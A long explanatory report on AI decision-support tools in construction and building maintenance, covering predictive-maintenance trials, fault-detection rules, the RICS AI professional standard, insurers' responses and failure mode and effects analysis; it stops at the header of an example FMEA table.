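# AI decision-support tools in construction and building management: failure-mode analysis, human review and audit trails

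## What AI decision-support tools do in buildings and on construction sites

A decision-support tool is software whose output a person, such as a quantity surveyor or facilities manager, uses to make a decision. Construction firms use these tools to estimate costs, plan schedules and find defects in photographs. Firms that run buildings use them for boilers, pumps, lifts and the air-handling units (AHUs) that filter, heat or cool air and blow it through the rooms.

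Predictive maintenance means scheduling repairs from data that suggest a machine is likely to fail. The older approaches are corrective maintenance, which waits for a breakdown, and preventive maintenance, which services the machine by the calendar or after a set amount of use. Bouabdallaoui, Lafhaj and colleagues (2021) write in *Predictive Maintenance in Building Facilities* that most building maintenance is still corrective. Apart from mandatory inspections, teams mainly respond to complaints and breakdowns, partly because money and staff are short. Lift inspectors in Korea rely mostly on experience and visual checks, and rarely analyse vibration, noise or electrical current, according to the 2025 paper *Development of Rule-Based Diagnostic Automation Technology for Elevator Fault Diagnosis*. With calendar servicing, firms pay for inspections a machine did not need and still get unplanned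 failures.

### From sensor to work order

In spring 2020, Bouabdallaoui and colleagues tested a predictive system at a sports facility near Paris, and their account is detailed enough for a reader to follow a warning from start to finish.

The team attached vibration devices to the outside of two air handling units (AHUs), three boilers and three double pumps, and added electricity meters to the AHUs. The devices uploaded readings every hour. More data came from the building management system (BMS), often called a building automation system, which consists of the networked sensors, controllers and operator screens that run a building's heating, ventilation and other services. Even one AHU can supply a lot of data. The 2026 paper *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* uses a public test dataset in which a single simulated AHU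 has 30 variables, including air temperatures, damper positions and fan speeds.

Raw readings need cleaning before a model can use them. Software removes irrelevant entries, fills gaps, deals with outliers and puts the numbers on a common scale. The readings may also need aligning, because different sensors often take them at different times. In *Physics-Informed Neural Network-Based Elevator Degradation Diagnosis and Early Warning*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had to align speed, voltage, load and door-status signals from a lift's control cabinet to a common timeline before they could calculate anything.

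The model at the Paris site was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder rebuilds the patterns in its training data, here about three months of readings, more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a large error can serve as a warning sign. Bouabdallaoui and colleagues used the square root of the average squared difference between the real and rebuilt readings as an anomaly score. They chose this method largely because it doesn't need labelled data on past faults, which buildings generally lack.

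An anomaly score becomes a warning only when it crosses a threshold that someone has chosen. In Paris, where scores ran from 0 to 0.0125, the researchers set the threshold at 0.0040 after agreeing with the users how many alerts were acceptable. The threshold therefore depended on how much checking the staff had time for, as well as on the condition of the machines. The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.005 does not mean that the boiler has a 0.5% chance of breaking.

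Some tools also account for how long the odd behaviour lasts. In the lift study, the software updates a risk score every second. It carries forward a fading share of the previous score and adds any new deviation beyond the normal range, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially the longer the deviation continues. A brief jolt therefore barely changes the score, while a motor that keeps drawing the wrong voltage soon raises it sharply. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin because Li and colleagues had only three hours of data from one healthy lift, which was moving for about 9% of that time, and constructed the degradation themselves.

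When a score passed the threshold, the Paris system posted a notice in the maintenance management software, where staff log jobs and work orders, and sent the facility manager a text message. The message gave the equipment's name, its location and the time, but not the cause, which someone had to find. The manager decided whether the warning needed a visit. If it did, a technician received a work order and reported whether there was a real fault. A specialist could later use those reports to retrain the model.

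Over 45 days the system produced four alerts. Technicians confirmed two, both for the same boiler on consecutive days, and reported no failure behind the other two. One air handling unit failed without an alert. The confirmed alerts came two days before the problem, which may be enough time to order a part or book a visit. The building was closed for the pandemic and its plant was running at a minimum, so these five events are not a sound basis for an accuracy figure.

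The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has published a short case study on predictive maintenance in commercial property. In its example, a lift motor runs hotter than usual, so the manager can plan a repair before the lift stops. RICS warns that poor data can cause a tool to miss real problems or trigger unnecessary work, and that staff may neglect routine inspections because the tool gives them a false sense of security. It advises firms to continue their ordinary preventive servicing alongside the software.

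### Four kinds of building software

Suppliers use the term "AI" for quite different tools, which are easiest to tell apart by their inputs and outputs.

| Kind of tool | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed alarm limit | One reading and a limit that an engineer chose in advance | An alarm when the reading crosses the limit |
| Rule-based fault detection and diagnostics (FDD) | Several related readings and the machine's operating mode | A specific inconsistency, which often points towards a cause |
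| Machine-learned anomaly detection | Past readings for training, then live readings | A score, and a warning above a threshold |
| Assistant based on a large language model (LLM) | A question in ordinary language, plus manuals, maintenance logs and sensor data | A written answer, summary or suggested diagnosis |

Fixed limits are the oldest and simplest kind, and they involve no AI. The Siemens documentation for one such system describes an alarm that occurs when a value, such as the temperature in a hot-water circuit, goes outside the range engineers set during configuration. According to FacilitiesNet's *Building Automation Systems*, the number of alarms on a typical day could easily overwhelm the operators. Fixed limits are also poor at catching slow wear, since a machine can get steadily worse while every reading stays within its range.

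Fault detection and diagnostics (FDD) software checks building-system data for signs of faults and suggests their causes. Rule-based FDD software compares readings with each other. CopperTree Analytics' *NIST APAR1* describes one such rule in a commercial product. When an air-handling unit (AHU) is heating, the air it supplies to the rooms should be warmer than the mixed air (outdoor air and returned room air) that enters the heating section. The software flags the unit if the supply air is more than 2 degrees colder than the mixed air for over 8 occupied hours in a week. Fixed alarm limits could miss this fault because both temperatures could be within their own limits. NIST, the US standards agency, tested a set of similar rules inside commercial AHU controllers at several sites in the 2000s.

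A machine-learning model learns the relationship from data, so nobody has to write it down, but the model depends heavily on its training data. Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa (2026), in *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support*, point out that the training data and the live data should follow the same statistical distribution. Data from an empty building in April, for example, don't represent August or full occupancy. Staff at the Paris facility said that changes of season and big events cause most of their breakdowns, but the three months of training data covered neither. Other models learn from labelled examples of faults, which are hard to get. Wang (2025), in *Fault-class coverage–aligned combined training for AFDD of AHUs across multiple buildings*, notes that laboratory and simulated data are easier to obtain but leave out much of the complexity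 of a working building.

This may be why published results vary so much. Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa found studies of AHUs and chillers in which random forests, a common machine-learning method, detected anywhere from 17% to 100% of the faults. A buyer can therefore infer very little about how well a product works from the claim that it "uses machine learning."

LLM assistants address a different problem. Much of what people know about a building is recorded in manuals, old logs and cryptic sensor names that differ between manufacturers. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of LLMs for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and rated three as near-term, 63 as research-only and none as ready for industry to adopt now. The search covered peer-reviewed work up to March 2026, but some of the models studied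 are very old by today's standards (one study fine-tuned GPT-3.5). Products have advanced since then. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) describes Honeywell's Forge Cognition, in pilot use at an NVIDIA campus, whose AI agents can coordinate actions across a building's existing systems without waiting for an operator.

Better models are of limited help if a building does not measure the right things. For example, an AI assistant cannot trace a complaint about a stuffy room to a dirty coil if no sensor shows the coil's behaviour. Jung (2026), in *Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?*, calculated what share of a fixed set of operational questions could be answered from a building's data. In a simulated office, the data was sufficient to answer 64% of the questions, and an AI agent answered 62%, though it was weaker at naming the cause of a fault.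 Across 37 real buildings, the median share that could be answered from the data was only 16%.

### Tools on construction sites

Construction tools work more with drawings, photographs and documents than with sensor data. According to the RICS case study on cost estimation, some tools automatically measure floor areas and count building elements from drawings or building information models (BIM, digital 3D models that carry data about each component). A quantity surveyor then uses those quantities as a starting point. If the drawing is incomplete, the tool may extract the wrong quantity or miss an element, making the cost estimate wrong. These tools also tend to lack project context, such as a constrained site or an alternative way of building. RICS therefore wants a qualified professional to review every final estimate.

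Scheduling tools look for patterns in data from past and current projects. Depending on the product, they give the project manager a suggested timeline, a list of risks, a plan for allocating people and equipment, or a comparison of scenarios, usually on a dashboard or a bar chart of tasks. Their weakness is similar to that of cost estimation tools, since they may have no information about site conditions or what the client expects.

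Other tools work on images. Defect-detection software processes photographs of a façade or concrete slab and marks areas that look like cracks, damp or missing parts. Site-safety cameras apply the same technique to live video and alert a supervisor when, for example, someone without a helmet walks into a work area. Document-review tools, which now mostly use LLMs, produce summaries of contracts, specifications and inspection reports, or lists of clauses that seem to conflict. The errors to look for in all these tools resemble those in predictive maintenance. For example, defect-detection software can mark a shadow as a crack or miss a real one.

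### What the buyer does not see

Firms buy most of these tools from suppliers. In an overview of the AI products surveyors use, RICS observes that the AI is usually a small part of a larger system. A BIM package might use AI only to detect clashes, such as a pipe that runs through a beam. The supplier may call the whole product "AI-powered" without saying which functions use AI.

In building management, too, FDD software typically sits on top of an existing BMS, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study reported in Buildings' *Can AI or automation fix your building inefficiencies?* The supplier R-Zero connects its AI platform to a building's existing BMS and occupancy data, according to Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026). This spares the owner from replacing equipment, but a warning may pass through several companies' products before anyone reads it. If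 the warning is wrong, it can be hard to tell which company's product failed.

RICS adds that technical information is generally limited to marketing material, use cases and high-level documentation. A facilities manager may not know whether a warning came from a written rule or a learned model, which buildings the training data came from, who chose the threshold, or whether last month's update changed it. This makes the output hard to trust fully or explain to a client. The RICS professional standard on AI, now in effect, tells firms to ask suppliers for such details before they buy.

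### False alarms, missed failures and an example portfolio

A false alarm, called a "false positive" in technical papers, is a warning with no real fault behind it. On 25 April 2020, the Paris system produced an alert for one of the AHUs, but the people on site reported no failure. Bouabdallaoui and colleagues suggest that such alerts can correspond to small anomalies that nobody reports as failures, so whether an alarm was false depends partly on how closely someone checked.

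A missed failure, or "false negative", is a real fault that drew no warning. The other AHU in the same trial broke down, and the system had produced nothing beforehand. Missed failures are easy to overlook when a firm reviews its tool, because there is no alert to look up. To find one, someone has to record the breakdown and then check what the tool had produced before it.

A failure mode is a way in which a system can fail to do its job. For example, the supply-air rule above should detect a leaking cooling valve that leaves the supply air 3 degrees colder than the mixed air while the AHU is heating. But if the supply-air sensor reads 4 degrees too high, the supply air appears 1 degree warmer than the mixed air, and the rule gives no warning. The failure mode is the biased sensor, and its effect is the missed leak. If the same sensor read 4 degrees too low, it could cause a false alarm on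 a unit that is working properly.

An invented example, with numbers chosen to keep the sums easy, shows how such errors add up over a year. A firm looks after 40 AHUs and 20 lifts. Once a week, a predictive-maintenance tool marks each machine as either "likely to fail" or "no warning". Over a 50-week year, that makes 3,000 machine-weeks, 60 of which precede a failure. As in real buildings, most machines are fine in most weeks.

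### Four views of what makes a tool safe to rely on

People disagree about why a firm should trust an AI decision-support tool. Some would rely on a named professional who judges the output and answers for it. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, who work at RICS, argue that an AI system can identify a defect but that its output is not advice, because the system takes no responsibility for it. Others would rely on failure analysis, in which the firm works out how the tool could go wrong, and what would happen next, before anyone uses it. A third group relies on measured performance and wants to see how often the tool was right on the building's own data. A fourth would let the tool act automatically within limits, arguing that a correct warning is worthless if nobody reads it before the machine breaks.

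A firm can combine all four, and many probably should, but they draw on the same budget and the same few people. An engineer who spends an afternoon checking this week's warnings has less time to go through last year's breakdowns and find the ones the tool missed.

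## The case for a named professional who judges the output

A client who hires a surveyor pays for an opinion that somebody will take responsibility for. Software can draft the opinion or supply evidence for it, but a client can't report a model to a regulator or call it to explain the opinion in court. Supporters of professional review therefore want a qualified person to decide whether an output is good enough to use, and to answer for that decision.

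Sawhney, Storey and Bagust give the example of an AI system that can summarise a lease quickly but miss how an unusual break clause affects a particular client. A surveyor can spot the omission, and they think this judgement turns the summary into advice. They expect judgement to become more valuable as AI use grows, because a fast answer is of little use if the client or an insurer can't rely on it.

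RICS gives a more practical reason for naming the person responsible for the decision. If somebody later questions the output, that person can explain why the firm used it. An English High Court judge took a similar view in *Cork v Smith*, a 2026 case about law firms' use of AI, saying that professionals "bear ultimate responsibility for their work" (cited in Bowen and Masser, 2026, *Professional Indemnity Insurance Update*).

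The best-documented harm from unchecked outputs also comes from law. Sawhney and colleagues cite a public database that listed more than 1,300 cases worldwide by early 2026, many of them involving invented citations submitted to courts. In one construction case, a US contract appeals board struck out a party's entire brief.

These cases are a good reason to make somebody responsible for checking, but they are weaker evidence that a named reviewer would make predictive maintenance safe. A lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes, and a surveyor can read the lease. If a tool marks a lift "no warning", the surveyor has nothing comparable to read. Checking may require a lift engineer, a site visit and vibration readings, and the answer may still be uncertain.

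### What the RICS standard requires

RICS has turned this view into rules in its professional standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), which took effect on 9 March 2026. According to the law firm Beale & Co, RICS is the first professional body to issue a binding global standard on AI. The standard binds RICS members and RICS-regulated firms in every country, although local law takes precedence where the two conflict. It does not bind a building owner whose in-house engineers have no connection with RICS. The standard also does not require anyone to use AI, according to *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* (Ward, 2026).

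RICS documents use "must" for mandatory requirements and "should" for recommended practice, where a firm may choose an alternative that works as well or better. Every requirement in the AI standard is a "must", and "should" appears in this sense only in the general definitions at the front. *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026), a briefing from the law firm CMS, instead describes the standard as a mixture of the two. Firms can choose the form their compliance takes. For example, they can write one standing policy instead of a new assessment for every job.

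The standard covers only outputs that have a "material impact" on a surveying service. A firm has to ask whether an output can influence the service and, if so, how. Pullinger and Rowlands give three examples: a document summary that a surveyor relies on when writing a report, text that makes up all or much of an opinion, and a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate for a fault. The third example describes predictive maintenance fairly well.

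Software that books meeting rooms would normally fall outside the material-impact test, but RICS warns that a customer-service chatbot or an assistant that writes emails to clients might fall inside it. A firm that finds a material impact must record the finding and its reasons. It does not have to record a finding of no material impact, because RICS dropped that idea after complaints about the paperwork. But RICS's Regulatory Tribunal has the final say on whether an impact was material, and a firm with no record may struggle to explain why it thought otherwise.

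Before the tool goes live, the firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the job. The assessment has to consider:

- the firm's services and the task in question
- other tools that could do it
- any available information on environmental and stakeholder impact
- data risks
- the risk of wrong or biased outputs, and the consequences if they occur.

The firm must also keep a register of its AI systems, listing each system's purpose, date of first use and next review date. A responsible-use policy must set out who does what, provide for training at least once a year, and explain how human judgement fits in. Users need a basic understanding of how AI systems work and fail.

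The firm must also keep a risk register that covers at least four risks: bias, erroneous outputs, gaps in what the firm knows about the system and its training data, and what happens to data the firm puts into the system. For each risk, the firm records the likelihood, the impact, a plan, its appetite for the risk and a red, amber or green rating. The people who make decisions about the firm's AI must update the register at least every quarter.

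Once the tool produces an output, a surveyor must decide whether it is reliable, using knowledge, skills, experience and "professional scepticism", meaning a questioning attitude to evidence. The decision must be in writing and list the assumptions, the main concerns, the reasons for them, anything that could reduce them, and a conclusion on whether the firm can reasonably use the output for its intended purpose. An appropriately qualified, named surveyor must prepare or supervise the decision and accept responsibility for the output's use. If the conclusion is that the firm cannot reasonably use the output, it must tell the client in writing.

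For automated or high-volume work, the standard accepts that firms generally needn't write a decision about each output, which would be absurd for a tool that produces thousands. They must instead take dip samples, random selections of outputs for detailed checking, at regular intervals. They remain accountable for every output, including the ones nobody looked at. Pullinger and Rowlands give no sample size or interval, and CMS suggests that norms may emerge as firms gain experience.

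Before using AI, firms must tell clients in writing when and for what purpose they will use it. The terms of engagement must also explain how a client can contest the use of AI or seek redress, whether the client can opt out, and, if the information is available, the extent of the firm's indemnity cover for AI. On request, the firm must describe the type of system, its limitations, the checks on the supplier and the decisions about reliability.

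In *RICS Global Standard*, an article from the construction consultancy RLB, Paul Beeston describes some clients who demand faster adoption of AI and others who want it kept off their projects. He finds that discussing data quality and security often persuades the reluctant ones.

### Questions for suppliers

Before buying a tool that will have a material impact, a firm must send the supplier written questions, follow them up where necessary, and record and assess the answers. The minimum list covers:

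- the system's environmental impact
- who took part in its development
- compliance with data and confidentiality law
- permissions for any data about individuals
- the accuracy, relevance and diversity of the training data, with known gaps and risks of bias
- the type and extent of the supplier's liability.

The list does not include measured error rates, so a firm can comply without asking how many real failures the tool has missed or what share of its warnings were correct. The firm must record how far anyone has tested the tool in practice for fitness for purpose, but the wording seems to allow an entry of "none".

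Some respondents to the public consultation wanted due diligence to concentrate on functionality, accuracy, data compliance and insurance. According to RICS's *Response to consultation on the Responsible use of AI professional standard* (2025), the expert working group thought the draft already did this, because judging functionality and accuracy requires knowing about the data behind a system. The group also declined to require surveyors to consider ranges of uncertainty, because it saw no stable consensus on acceptable ranges. In the final revisions, RICS removed a requirement to consider possible weaknesses in the algorithms.

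The reply about data is only partly convincing. Knowing the training data helps a surveyor guess where a tool will perform poorly, but it doesn't show how often the tool will be wrong. The Paris system learned from the machines it monitored, and one air-handling unit still failed without an alert. However, the RICS list is a minimum, and the firm's own assessment must use whatever information is available to consider the risk of wrong outputs. A careful firm can add error rates to its letter.

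### The example portfolio on its first day

Suppose RICS regulates the firm that looks after the example portfolio's 40 AHUs and 20 lifts for a client. The tool's weekly outputs identify the machines staff should inspect, so they almost certainly have a material impact. The following documents should exist when the tool goes live.

| Document | What it would contain for this portfolio |
|---|---|
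| Material-impact record | The finding that the tool influences which machines staff inspect, with reasons |
| Supplier file | The written questions, the answers, any reminders, and the extent of practical testing |
| Assessment of whether AI is the right tool | A comparison with calendar servicing and rule-based FDD, plus the consequences of false alarms and missed failures |
| System register | The tool, its purpose, the date of first use and the date of the next review |
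| Responsible-use policy | Who buys, uses and checks the tool, annual training, and the arrangements for dip samples |
| Risk register | The four compulsory risks, each with a likelihood, an impact, a plan, the firm's risk appetite and a colour |
| Client terms | Where the tool comes into the service, how to object or seek redress, whether the client can opt out, and any available details of indemnity cover |

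The firm could combine several of these in one file. The file would not yet contain reliability decisions or dip-sample results, because the tool has produced no output to judge.

From then on there are 60 outputs a week. If each written decision took ten minutes, a surveyor would spend ten hours a week on them, mostly writing about healthy machines. The firm would therefore probably use the high-volume rule. It might write individual decisions for the machines marked "likely to fail" and take dip samples from the rest. But only 2% of machine-weeks precede a failure, so a small random sample may well contain none.

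The firm also has to decide whose name goes on the decision. A surveyor who is good at leases may know little about lift motors. A lift engineer could prepare the decision under the surveyor's supervision, but the surveyor would then be accountable for a judgement that is mostly someone else's. This is common in professional work, but it doesn't quite fit the argument for expert judgement, which depends on the accountable person being the expert.

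Even with all seven documents in order, the firm might not know how many of the year's 60 failures the tool is likely to catch.

### What other professional bodies ask for

Other bodies largely agree about who is responsible. They differ in how much they make firms do about it.

The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Playbook 2024* (2024) is non-binding guidance from the Chartered Institute of Building (CIOB), a professional body for construction, and its chapters give their authors' own views. In the law chapter, May Winfield, a construction lawyer at the engineering firm Buro Happold, writes that generative AI is a tool like a calculator, and that clients rely on professional services whatever tools the professional uses. Winfield's short checklist covers confidentiality and copyright, whether anyone has checked the quality or accuracy of a result before relying on it, and whether staff have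 a governance process or guide to follow.

Unlike the RICS list, the playbook prompts a firm to write down in advance how it will measure success. Its template for planning an AI project has a box for evaluation metrics, which for the example portfolio could be the number of failures caught and the number of wasted visits. The template is optional and sets no pass mark.

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* is more practical. It suggests seven questions for any new project that will use AI, including whether clients know about it, whether there is a clear process for handling problems, and whether the firm regularly evaluates its tools. It also suggests, as one safeguard, that a senior engineer review any structural design that AI produces. It says firms should give staff a way to report concerns, possibly anonymously, and be able to shut down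 an unsafe tool and trace projects where related errors may have gone unnoticed. The RICS standard has no equivalent of this tracing step, which would be useful after a faulty update to a maintenance tool. The guidance also recommends keeping some tools away from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process themselves.

The American bodies put more emphasis on the licensed engineer. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) argues that AI cannot be accountable or replace an engineer's judgement, and it extends the engineer's responsibility beyond design to operations and maintenance. The statement is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't explain how an engineer should check AI output.

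The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants the people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. It also calls for testing, continuous monitoring, and as much care with upgrades as with the original launch. If lawmakers adopted this position, some of the responsibility that RICS places on the user would move to the supplier. An NSPE workgroup is consulting engineering firms, insurers and lawyers about gaps in current practice, according to the page for an October event, NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026).

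NSPE's *Responsible Charge* defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work from conception to completion, in contrast to reviewing documents after someone has prepared them. A surveyor who reads a finished list of warnings every Monday is closer to a reviewer. To come closer to responsible charge, the surveyor would need a say in which sensors the tool uses and how its threshold is set.

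US licensing boards have begun to circulate similar advice. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passes on a 2025 statement from NCEES, the national council of such boards. Under that statement, licensed professionals must check AI outputs independently before using them and must not use AI to practise outside their competence. Idaho had not adopted the statement into law when the board sent it out in January.

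Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, agrees that sign-off is personal and an engineer cannot delegate it to a tool. But *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (Cortis, Edman and colleagues, 2026) sets different checks for different levels of risk. Tidying up text needs only a basic review. Preliminary analysis needs a competent engineer to compare the output with known data, calculations or standards. Anything that influences safety-critical elements, legal compliance or formal sign-off needs formal verification and independent review. A firm with the example portfolio could put an office AHU in the middle group and a lift's brakes in the top one. RICS has a single threshold, so both would need the same documents.

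### How many firms follow the standard

RICS surveyed the industry in the first quarter of 2026. Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026) report 3,148 responses, 1,883 from construction and 1,265 from commercial property. They gave the UK responses a low weight to keep them from dominating the global figures.

About two-thirds of the construction respondents reported at least some use of AI, compared with slightly more than half in the 2025 survey. Much of this use is tentative. In both construction and commercial property, 39% of respondents were running early pilots. Regular use in specific processes was less common, at 19% in construction and 29% in commercial property, and only 4% and 6% respectively reported widespread or full use. Almost two-thirds of construction respondents described their organisations as unprepared or minimally prepared.

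Alignment with the standard was low. In construction, 43% of respondents said their organisations were not aligned, as did 32% in commercial property. Most of them did not know the standard existed (26% and 19% of all respondents in each sector, respectively). Only 14% in construction and 22% in commercial property claimed strong or full alignment. The most common answer in both sectors was partial alignment.

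These figures are a little unfair to RICS. The standard had been in force for at most a few weeks when people answered, and it may not bind some of the respondents. But people were grading their own organisations, and RICS had published the text the previous September. Storey and colleagues conclude that publicity would help more than tackling resistance, which seems right about awareness. It is harder to tell whether the partially aligned firms have started with the useful parts.

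One construction respondent worried that newly qualified staff were already using AI and "blindly trusting it". Another feared that AI could make it harder to develop graduates. If a tool's safety depends on the judgement of experienced people, firms have to keep developing such people. Juniors have traditionally gained experience by doing the routine work that AI now does.

### How insurers treat AI

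Professional indemnity insurance pays claims when a client loses money through a professional's negligence, so insurers care whether a named person actually checks the AI tool's output. Underwriters at the Lloyd's market in London expect a large AI loss to affect this type of cover most, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Professional indemnity faces biggest impact from AI loss event, say underwriters* (2026).

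So far, UK insurers have mostly responded by asking questions. Miller's *Professional Indemnity*, a broker's bulletin on the construction market in early 2025, reports that proposal forms now often include questions about AI. Lockton's *Construction professionals*, another broker's guide, adds that underwriters often also ask to see the firm's AI policy. Lockton had seen no AI-related indemnity claims when the guide was written, but such claims can arrive long after the mistake.

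RICS tells its members that its minimum policy wording does not exclude AI used to support normal business. A firm that develops and sells AI tools should tell its insurer, because this work may not count as normal business. RICS adds that insurers increasingly require business versions of AI products, which protect data better than the public versions.

RICS expects judges to take its professional standards into account, and Bowen and Masser warn that a court may find surveyors negligent if they rely on AI outputs without complying with those standards. They also suggest that insurance policies may need exclusions for unsupervised or unmanaged AI use. Such exclusions would give firms a financial reason to keep a professional in the process. But insurers would have to define "unsupervised", and a tool that staff check only by dip sample could be hard to classify.

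The American market is harsher. Standard forms that remove generative AI from general liability policies have been available since January (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force and no product from a state-licensed insurer to replace the lost cover. By November, the exclusions were also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, the US equivalent of professional indemnity (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*). Some UK insurers are instead writing AI cover explicitly into their policies (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*).

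An exclusion for generative AI might affect an LLM assistant that drafts a maintenance report but not a model that scores vibration readings. A firm planning to use both would need to check the definitions in its policy, and would be wise to ask its broker before either tool goes live.

### Objections, and how RICS answers them

RICS consulted on a draft of the standard in spring 2025 and received 71 responses, nearly all from individuals. Of those who responded, 61% thought the draft's expectations were realistic and 64% said they could adopt the standard. The most common estimate of the time needed to comply was three to six months, but answers ranged from 21 hours to two years. The sample was small and self-selected, and few respondents had experience of specialist tools. 53% used only generic products such as ChatGPT, and 36% used no AI for surveying services.

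Many of the complaints concerned paperwork. Some respondents feared that documenting low-risk systems would take time away from dangerous ones, and wanted requirements proportionate to each tool's risk. RICS replied that the standard already excludes low-risk uses, because it applies only where AI has a material impact, and that a more flexible risk-based approach would be too subjective to regulate. It considers quarterly reviews common and not onerous. It also tells firms that they can keep records in any form that shows they met the requirements.

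RICS has a point about enforcement, since a firm that grades its own risks has an incentive to grade them low. But deciding what counts as "material impact" is still subjective. And once a tool meets that threshold, the same documents apply whether it is summarising a service contract or warning about a lift. The objectors are probably right that this could spread attention too thinly.

Small firms have a harder time meeting the standard. Even Cusack and Everett (2025), two lawyers who support its aims, say in *A new era for surveyors* that the additional burden is clear. The consultancy McBains wrote in *Building* that it added the requirements to its central risk register, began quarterly reviews and set up a group of "AI champions" to support them. A sole trader can't do that, and would be reviewing their own decisions. RICS refused to write a separate standard for sole traders but promised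 a short summary and sample forms, which should save time but can't provide a second reviewer.

One respondent suggested compulsory audits by outside auditors. RICS thought these would cost too much and put firms off using AI, and that few auditors could yet do the work. It more firmly rejected a proposal to let firms share AI-generated content with a clear disclaimer. It called disclaimers "wholly inappropriate" because every client should receive human judgement, whether or not they would have accepted the disclaimer.

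The most important objection for predictive maintenance is that suppliers may not answer the questions, which RICS accepts. If a supplier provides little or no information, the firm must identify the risks this creates, enter them in the risk register and decide whether to go ahead. It can also look for public information about the product or take legal advice. This approach is realistic because a small firm can't force a large software company to disclose information, and a ban on buying from suppliers that don't answer might exclude much of the market.

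But the reply leaves the named surveyor in a difficult position. Suppose the supplier of the example tool won't reveal which buildings its training data came from. The risk register now has an accurate amber entry, but the surveyor knows no more about the tool than before. Professional scepticism is a reason to be careful with next Monday's list, but it doesn't help the surveyor work out which of the machines marked "no warning" to worry about. The firm would have to investigate the tool's weaknesses itself to find that out.

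## The case for analysing failures before the tool is used

Safety engineers would start that investigation before anyone switches the tool on. They agree that a professional should review the outputs, but think review comes too late unless the firm already knows what to look for. The surveyor responsible for the example portfolio sees 60 outputs on a Monday morning. A lift marked "no warning" because it is working properly looks the same as one marked "no warning" because its data connection failed on Thursday. If the surveyor knows that this tool reports "no warning" when data is missing, checking the connection takes a minute. Otherwise, even a very sceptical surveyor will probably approve the output.

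Safety engineers also want limits outside the model, meaning rules and devices that still work when the model is wrong. Many of these are cheap and simple. A thermostat that shuts down an air-handling unit before its coil freezes doesn't depend on a prediction, and neither does a rule against postponing a lift inspection because of the tool's output.

The usual method for this work is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a structured table of how each part or function can fail, with causes, effects, detection and actions. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) traces the idea to a 1949 US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals now use it too. The US Department of Defense set out a later military version in *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis*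 (1980), which required engineers to document all probable failures, work out how each affects the system, and rank them by severity. They also had to identify single failure points, where one failure is enough to stop the whole system. If one gateway carries the data from all 20 lifts, it is a single failure point for the monitoring, though not for the lifts.

### How an FMEA works

The current international standard for failure-mode analysis is IEC 60812, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)*, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission in 2018. It covers hardware, software, processes and human action, so a team can list a worn bearing, a software bug and a misread email in the same table. Its examples include a coffee-maker, a blood-sugar calculator and the process of ordering a drug from a pharmacy. The standard gives no specific guidance on safety applications,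 so a firm with lifts still needs the lift safety rules.

The team starts by setting the scope and boundaries of the analysis, the criteria for acting on a failure mode, and the form of the records. The boundary matters a lot with AI tools because a team that analyses only the model will miss failures in the sensor that supplies its data and in the text message that delivers the warning.

Barsalou recommends a team from several departments. For the example portfolio, the team might consist of the facilities manager, a controls engineer, a lift engineer and a representative of the supplier. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), which works through a simplified FMEA for a medical system, stresses the need for in-house expertise on AI. Many facilities firms have none, and the supplier's representative may be reluctant to list the product's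 faults.

The team then fills in the table. These are the main steps, with a lost data feed from the lifts as the example:

1. The team divides the system into elements and writes down each one's function. The gateway must deliver readings from every lift, every hour.
2. For each function, the team lists the failure modes. Here, the gateway stops sending but the tool still marks the lifts "no warning".
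3. It records how anyone would notice today. The supplier's dashboard shows the time of the last reading, but it is nobody's job to look.
4. It works out the effects, both local and final. The scores go stale, and eventually a lift breaks down with people inside and no warning beforehand.
5. It looks for causes, such as a power cut, an expired SIM card or a changed password.
6. It rates how much the failure mode matters compared with the others.
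7. It chooses an action. The supplier could add a third output, "no data", for any machine that has sent nothing for 24 hours.
8. It gives the action to a named person with a due date, and rates the failure mode again when the work is complete.

People easily confuse causes, faults and symptoms. Some fault-detection tools list abnormal supply airflow in an air-handling unit (AHU) as a fault, although it is a symptom of something else, such as a failing fan. *Development of FDD-ON* (Chen, Fricke and colleagues, 2026) separates faults from symptoms in an open library of 469 fault types, 468 symptoms and 447 impacts for heating, cooling and ventilation equipment. A team could check whether its tool can detect each AHU fault in the library. According to Chen and colleagues, most algorithms check only whether a reading is too high or too low. They often neglect slow or oscillating readings, which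 can point to a fouled coil or an unstable valve. The library doesn't cover lifts or faults in the monitoring software.

### A table for the example portfolio

A full FMEA can run to hundreds of lines. The shorter example below is invented, like the portfolio. It has eight rows for the predictive-maintenance tool and one for an LLM that summarises documents on a construction project.

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Detection today | Action and owner |
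|---|---|---|---|---|
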